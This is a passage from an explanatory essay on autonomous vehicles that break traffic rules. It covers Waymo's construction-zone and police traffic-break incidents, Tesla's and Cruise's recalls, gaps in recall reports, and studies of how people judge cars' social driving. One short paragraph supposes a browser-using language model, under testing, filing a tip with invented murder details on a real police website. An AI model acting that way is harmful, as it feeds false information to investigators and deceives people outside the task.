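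Another part of the remedy slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, without waiting for a firm classification. Waymo also expanded the role of remote assistance when a car enters such a zone.

Waymo started installing the new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Six days later the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The DMV's spokesperson called the "recurring incursions" into active zones an imminent hazard to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that its recent encounters with construction zones on Route 101 had caused no injuries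 or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

The order bars Waymo's cars from freeways rather than prohibiting a kind of action, so nobody has to decide whether a particular car entered a closure. It will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem by proving that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The demonstration would have to include unusual closures, because the June update presumably worked in the situations Waymo tested, yet the cars still entered a closed section in November.

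### A rule that lasts a few minutes

The day after the incident on Route 101, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. In this manoeuvre, called a *traffic break*, patrol cars slow or stop all the lanes behind them. A driverless Waymo car reached the stopped traffic and tried to get around it. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a passenger's video in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. An officer swerved into the gap, and the car eventually returned to the queue.

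The officers closed the road by driving their patrol cars slowly across the lanes, which counted as an order to stay behind them until they drove away. The road ahead of them was otherwise open, with no cones, signs or painted line across it. Five minutes earlier or later, moving into the same gap would have been an ordinary lane change.

A programmer can easily rank an officer's instruction above signs and general rules, but it is harder to make the car recognise the instruction. A patrol car travelling slowly with its lights on may be leading a traffic break, looking for an address or about to pull someone over. Human drivers infer which from the whole scene, including whether everyone else has stopped behind it.

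California's two-minute rule for clearing a fleet out of an area did not help, because the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Officers are unlikely to mark out an area on a computer for a few minutes of debris clearing, so a car has to recognize a traffic break by observing it. The Waymo car did so only after an officer had physically closed the gap, by which time it no longer had to interpret the situation.

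### Two earlier recalls

Tesla's 2022 recall addressed a deliberate feature, not an error in how the software interpreted the situation. The company's report to NHTSA covered nearly 54,000 cars with a driver-assistance system that a human had to supervise. If the driver had switched on the "rolling stop" function, the car could go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping. The software first checked several conditions, including that it had detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and that the roads had speed limits of 30 miles an hour or less.

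The function worked only when the car recognised the junction as an all-way stop, so the car had the legally relevant fact. Tesla had added a category, the rolling stop, that many drivers would recognise from their own habits but that does not exist in traffic law. A stop sign requires a complete stop, whether or not anyone is near. Tesla fixed this by removing the function, which was simpler than any of the repairs Waymo has had to make.

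A far more serious case involved Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, and stopped. Its software classified the collision as an impact on the car's side, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car therefore moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed a recall covering 950 vehicles the following month.

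Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but the car miscategorized this collision and pulled over when it should have stayed still. A person who saw the first few seconds would have known not to move the car, even without knowing any traffic law. A system can therefore miscategorize physical events as well as legal ones, and the physical errors may be more dangerous.

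### Sorting the cases by cause

A car can break a rule because it misses a fact, puts the facts it registers in the wrong category, or has the right categories in the wrong order. It can also do what its developer intended, under a category the law doesn't recognise.

| Case | Cause | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong priority, involving a company category the law doesn't recognise | Waymo |
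| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Wrong category, supplied by a person | NTSB, in a preliminary account |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Missed fact | Waymo |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Wrong priority, missed fact or both | Waymo |
| Route 101 closure, 5 November 2026 | Not published | – |
| Traffic break, 6 November 2026 | Probably a wrong category | Highway Patrol and a passenger's video |
| Tesla's rolling stops | Company category the law doesn't recognise | Tesla |
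| Cruise's pullover | Wrong category | Cruise |

The first row shows how much the table's labels depend on judgment. Three things had to go wrong together in the autumn of 2025: the software made a poor prediction, treated the predicted situation as impeding a priority vehicle, and ranked avoiding that above waiting. Correcting any one of these would have prevented at least some of the incidents. "Wrong priority" is the natural label mainly because Waymo chose to fix the priority. If its engineers had restored the old prediction method instead, the table would probably list the same incidents as a missed fact.

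The entry for the traffic break is the least certain, because the car's hesitation fits two explanations. The car may have recognized the patrol cars as police but failed to treat them as a barrier, or it may not have recognized them as police.

Still, the sorting helps an engineer choose a repair. Better cameras or an up-to-date list of closures would have helped in Phoenix but wouldn't have prevented Tesla's rolling stops. A new ranking could have prevented the incidents of autumn 2025 but not the one on 12 January. The categories deserve at least as much attention as the sensors, since most of the cases with a published cause involve a category or a priority. However, eight cases that attracted regulators or reporters can't show how common each cause is, because a car that misses a stop sign on an empty street at night may leave no record outside the company.

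### What the companies' reports leave out

Much of the table depends on recall reports, which developers write themselves. A company has to describe the defect accurately, but it decides how much to explain. In both of Waymo's reports, the "Description of the cause" field is blank, and what explanation there is appears under the description of the defect. Neither report contains the rules or their order, so an outsider can't check what else the software ranks below getting out of a bus's way, or whether that includes stopping for a pedestrian or a red light.

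The counts are also hard to compare. Waymo listed 12 citations "related to this behavior", but Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reported that the Austin school district's police had cited the company 20 times. Waymo may have left out citations that it attributed to other causes, in which case its count depends on its own diagnosis. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported that NHTSA's recent query listed eight citations from the district and withheld the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

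The reports also don't give a rate. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025, so 12 citations come to about one for every 1.5 million miles. Most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so it would be more useful to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they waited for properly. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the report doesn't include the numbers.

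A recall report can't establish that a remedy works either, since the company usually files it before the remedy has had much use. In both of Waymo's recalls, similar incidents followed the update. Five of the Austin incidents happened in November 2025, after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software. The last cars didn't get the update until November 17, so some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had it yet. But every car had it by the time of the incidents in January and March.

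The NTSB's account of 12 January is more useful than either recall report in one respect, because it gives the exact question, the answer and the order of events. These show that the car stopped correctly and then acted on a false classification. The Board obtained these details through its investigation, with the company's cooperation. Regulators who want to know why a car broke a rule should ask for the same record: what the software registered, which category it assigned, and which rule prevailed.

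### A false tip to the police

Agents that act only through software could make similar mistakes. Suppose a developer is testing a language model that can use a web browser, and the model fills in a tip form on a real police website with invented details about an unsolved murder. The primitive actions, filling in the form and sending it, would count as completing a task in a closed exercise. On a live police site they count as giving information to investigators, whatever the purpose of the test, because the police use the form to collect tips. Cutting off the model's internet access during tests would prevent the false tip, but it would also prevent many harmless actions, and the model still couldn't tell a practice site from a real one.

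## Studies of how people classify what a car does

Official names for a car's movements come from traffic law and recall reports, but social custom has no official text. Researchers therefore have to work out what a movement counts as socially by watching how people react or asking them.

### When a halt counts as giving way

A self-driving car that stops in the road may be giving way, hesitating or blocking traffic. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes research by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, who analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. Enthusiasts had filmed them from the back seats of self-driving cars. In one video, a family of four is standing at the kerb of an American residential street with no pedestrian crossing:

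1. The car approaches and slows down.
2. The two adults wave it on.
3. The car stops right next to the family and stays there for 11 seconds.
4. The family starts to cross.
5. The car moves off, and the family jumps back onto the pavement.
6. The passenger opens the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is driving itself.

The adults seem to have read the slow approach as an offer to let them cross, which they declined. When the car stopped anyway, they waited and then accepted. According to Brown, the car had stopped to avoid hitting them and couldn't interpret their signals. The difference affects when the car may move again. If it is only keeping clear of pedestrians, it can move as soon as its software predicts a clear path, but if it is giving way, it has to stay until the family has crossed or clearly refused.

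In many American states, pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk must give way to cars, so the car could probably have lawfully driven on at first. By custom, it gave up that priority by standing still beside people who wanted to cross, though no statute specifies how long a car must stand still before it loses priority.

The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* reports that halting was the cars' most common response to unusual situations, even banal ones. Brown's *The halting problem* (2021) points out that halting can cause a standoff at four-way stops, because pausing is a way of yielding. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes cars that stop, take a long time to decide, start at the same moment as another car and stop again. Other drivers can't tell whether the car is going. Hannah Pelikan, who films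 self-driving shuttle buses for the same project, says human interaction has no "time-out mode", so a car can't stop to think without seeming to communicate something.

Gaps cause similar trouble. In an earlier collection of 93 videos, mostly of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Brown found a case in which the car left a gap that was a safety margin under the manufacturer's rules, but another driver followed custom and took it as an invitation to merge (reported in Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist*).

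People use the surroundings to classify each other's movements too. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) studied eight hours of video from a self-driving shuttle in the Swiss town of Sion. One street on its route is 2.40 metres wide, too narrow for a pedestrian to share with the 2.11-metre-wide shuttle. In one clip, a man about to enter the street sees the shuttle coming and stops behind the corner. A woman walking out of the street looks hard at him. About half a second later she glances over her shoulder, sees the shuttle behind her and walks on. His stopping probably looked odd to her until she saw the shuttle he was giving way to. A camera that tracked only the man would have recorded the same movement before and after her glance.

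A pedestrian giving way to the shuttle in a narrow street stands much like someone waiting to cross the road, but their path runs alongside the shuttle's rather than across it. Mlynář and colleagues didn't want to rely only on their own interpretation, so they selected 18 of the 35 instances they found, in which the safety operator on board acknowledged the pedestrian, or the pedestrian visibly stopped walking or resumed once the shuttle had passed.

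The main strength of video studies is that they use the next person's response as evidence, but a response doesn't necessarily show how that person judged the car's action. The family's jump shows that they expected the car to stay where it was, not that they thought it had broken a rule. The YouTube clips also can't be used to estimate how often such encounters happen, because people are more likely to upload unusual rides.

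Human drivers can also gesture, whereas an empty self-driving taxi has no one inside to do so. In video from Boston, Şahin İppoliti and Weibert (2025) found more gestures in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers used them to settle who should go, and pedestrians used them to say thank you.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Interviews can bring out reasons that video doesn't show. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) held online interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, nearly all in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The experts worked through a questionnaire at their own pace while the researcher mostly listened.

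The opening questions asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects matter. The researchers separated each recommended behaviour from the reason for it, then sorted the reasons into thirteen categories. They also assigned each reason to one of four levels: normative (laws and principles), strategic (the whole trip), tactical (encounters with other road users) or operational (moment-to-moment control).

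| Category of reason | Levels | An example of what experts wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Normative, tactical, operational | Log any red light the car runs |
| Social legitimacy | Normative, tactical | Avoid driving in a way that seems threatening |
| Environmental responsibility | Normative, strategic | Drive smoothly to save fuel |
| Fairness and equality | Normative, strategic, tactical | Treat pedestrians and occupants alike |
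| Efficiency and trip optimisation | Strategic, tactical | Avoid needless stops |
| User and public acceptance | Strategic, tactical | Drive in a way passengers find acceptable |
| Cultural and norm adaptation | Normative, strategic, tactical | Adapt to local habits of yielding |
| Risk minimisation and safety assurance | All four | Leave extra room where something blocks the view |
| Human interaction management | Normative, strategic, tactical | Slow down to show pedestrians that they can cross |
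| Comfort and user experience | Strategic, tactical | Avoid harsh braking |
| Continuous vehicle control | Operational | Monitor the surroundings for the whole trip |
| Control transition | Operational | Warn a human driver in good time before handing over |
| Driver and system vigilance | Operational | Don't rely on a human staying alert |

The experts then watched a clip of a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with a solid double yellow line, which cars may not cross. No safe passing zone is visible ahead, but the opposite lane is empty for the moment.

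Those who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Many who predicted overtaking assumed that a human would take over, which can't happen in a driverless taxi. Of the experts who also said what the car *should* do, only one, who worked on the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said that it should stay behind. Several said that it should overtake even if this broke the rule, because a slow car holds up traffic, frustrates passengers and may put pressure on the cyclist, who might feel pushed by a car that is legally just following.

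One expert thought overtaking would be legal in Britain, where drivers may cross the line to pass a cyclist going less than 10 miles an hour. The cyclist in the clip is moving at half the car's speed, so that exception would apply only if the car was going less than 20 miles an hour.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first and that obeying the law should be the default. They would allow limited departures from the law, even for comfort or efficiency, if these did not reduce safety. This is more permissive than California's certification rule, which allows exceptions only to enhance safety. Their conclusion does not settle which customs a car should follow. One of the experts who favoured passing the cyclist would also let a car exceed the speed limit to match traffic, but wanted it to obey the rules at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore them.

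The answers can't be treated as a vote on the right manoeuvre, because the questions about the clip asked what would happen, and experts gave opinions on what should happen only if they volunteered them. The interviews do show that people can agree that safety comes first and still disagree about the manoeuvre, because some saw the risk in overtaking and others in holding up traffic.

### What a crowd found reasonable

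Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected many more judgments in *The Reasonable Crowd* by asking a simpler question. They showed people pairs of simulated videos of a car driving through the same scene in two ways, and asked which way of driving was more reasonable. Sixty-five people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

The researchers, most of them at the self-driving car company Motional, compared the answers with a rulebook of 14 driving rules, which specialists had written and ranked by priority without seeing the data. The rulebook's ranking matched the crowd's choice in 78.9 per cent of the pairs it could rank. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the crowd's answers, reached 82.3 per cent, and the median participant agreed with the crowd's overall ranking 84.1 per cent of the time.

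The disagreements between people and the rulebook are more informative about the order of the rules. In one pair of videos, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks keeping to the correct side above clearance, so under it the close pass is better. All 14 people who compared the videos preferred the one where the car strays. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher-ranked rule if it falls below a threshold learned from data.

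The designer could put this threshold in the ranking of the rules, so that avoiding a large breach of the lower rule takes priority over avoiding a small breach of the higher one. Or the designer could put it in the definition of driving on the wrong side, so that a few centimetres over the line don't count. Both would match the crowd's answers here, but with the second, the car's record would show no breach. People didn't have to give reasons, so their answers can't show which option is closer to what they thought. The researchers recommend asking for comments next time.

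Other pairs exposed faults in the rules themselves. One rule set a minimum distance from pedestrians on the pavement, and the car changed lanes to keep to it. All 14 people preferred the version in which the car stayed in its lane and passed closer. When the pedestrian was on the road, 33 of 34 people preferred a slower car to a much faster one, although the slower car broke the clearance rule by more. The data also suggested that the list needed a rule about giving way at a crosswalk, which it lacked.

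The crowd's answers aren't a safe guide in every case. In one pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people preferred the collision with the vehicle. Two of the models trained on the crowd's answers ranked the collision with the pedestrian as better. Some of the simulated videos didn't show clearly whether a collision had happened, which may explain some odd answers. The rulebook avoids this mistake because it ranks collisions with people as worst, regardless of the data.

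Participants judged invented cases set in sunny weather, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The study can therefore show how people rank passing too close against crossing the line, but not how they would negotiate with a car that has stopped beside them.

### Wording and purpose

When the experts recommended crossing the double yellow line, they put the rule's purpose ahead of its wording. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about a similar rule, "no vehicles in the park". Lon Fuller asked whether it would forbid a war memorial made from a military truck in working order. The truck is a vehicle, but if the rule exists to protect people in the park from traffic, a truck on a plinth does no harm.

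*An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* reports experiments on how ordinary people decide such cases. Both a rule's wording and its purpose affected whether they thought someone had broken it, and wording mattered more overall. People gave more weight to the rule's moral purpose when they judged spontaneously, and to its wording when the task encouraged analysis.

If the same holds for traffic, a pedestrian who sees a car cross a line for a moment may excuse it, while an investigator who studies the recording may call it a violation. This is only a prediction, because the experiments weren't about driverless cars. Researchers could test it by showing the same clip under both conditions.

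Purpose is also hard to write into a program, because one rule can have a narrow purpose and a broad one. Suppose the double line exists to prevent head-on collisions, or more generally to keep everyone on the road safe:

| What the car does | Keeps to the wording? | Avoids the risk of a head-on collision? | Keeps everyone safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays well behind the cyclist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
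| Squeezes past within its lane | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crosses the line with a long, clear view | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crosses the line on a blind bend | No | No | No |

A program that used the narrow purpose would allow the car to squeeze past the cyclist, while one that used the broad purpose would have to calculate safety directly, and the line would add little to that calculation.

A rule's wording can also depend on an institutional fact while its purpose depends on a physical one. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* gives the example of a disabled parking space, where parking without a permit is illegal whatever the driver's health. A person who can barely walk but has no permit breaks the rule's wording, even though the rule exists to help such people. A car could check a permit in a database far more easily than it could judge how well its passenger walks.

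### Public opinion and local differences

There is less evidence about how the public judges cars that bend traffic rules. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian and Azad, 2025) surveyed 116 people about a self-driving golf cart moving among pedestrians. Respondents expected it to follow common traffic rules around groups of pedestrians, even in a space without lanes. This suggests that people apply categories from the road in places where the law may not, but it doesn't show whether they would forgive a car for breaking the law on a road.

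Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, designed a car that copies nearby human drivers when they all behave the same way, for instance by pulling over for an ambulance it hasn't recognised. In a user study, people were surprisingly tolerant of the mistakes such a car might make. But people who tolerate an occasional mistake may not approve of a policy of breaking rules, and they may be less forgiving of a company that programs thousands of cars to break them.

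Customs also differ between places. One expert in the 2025 interviews gave the opinion that cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States may care equally about avoiding harm but behave differently at pedestrian crossings. The crowd's judgments came from drivers with North American experience and the shuttle videos from one Swiss town, so comparing the studies can't separate the effect of place from the effect of method. Showing the same clips to people in several countries would be a better test.

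### Writing custom down or learning it from examples

Some customs can become action types. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, by social scientists working with Nissan's engineers, describes a practice they call *piggybacking*. Three cars, one blue, one yellow and one red, are at a four-way stop. Blue arrived before yellow and should go first, but red is crossing in front of blue. Yellow's path is clear, so yellow goes at the same time as red. This breaks the order-of-arrival rule, but other drivers accept it.

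The engineers were keen to program piggybacking because their software already had the necessary terms. The rule is roughly that the later of two cars to arrive may go first if a third car is blocking only the earlier one. A designer could store this as a social action type alongside the legal type, which would still record that the yellow car went out of turn.

Other behaviour was much harder to write down. The engineers wanted diagrams showing when a pedestrian changes from "waiting" to "crossing". In one example, two women step into the street and stop, and one points while the other looks that way. A human driver sees that they are together and working out where to go, and drives on. In another, a woman takes a large step into the road behind a parked car. She is walking round to the driver's door, not crossing. The social scientists could list posture, gaze and position, but they thought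 such a list missed something social and might not fit the next person who did the same thing in a different way.

The researchers designed a strip of lights to let the car negotiate with people on the street, and tested it on a remote-controlled toy car. Negotiation would have required the car to perceive people continuously and adapt to their reactions, which the system could not yet do, so they limited the strip to displaying the car's intended actions.

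Learning from examples avoids the need for a complete definition. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an algorithm, based on data from human drivers' interactions, for intersections where it is unclear who should yield. Motional has released 20,000 unusual driving scenarios with human-checked explanations, so that models can learn the reasons for a decision as well as the decision. But examples contain bad habits as well as good ones, as when human drivers passed the school bus in Austin.

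A mixed design seems more promising. A network could learn from local footage how likely people are to interpret a car's stopping as giving way. A written rule could then require a car that has given way to stay still until the people have crossed or waved it on. In the case of the family at the kerb, the adults' wave would have let the car continue without stopping. If it had stopped anyway, the rule would have kept it there once they stepped into the road. Engineers could read and correct the written rule, but they would need new footage wherever people give way differently.
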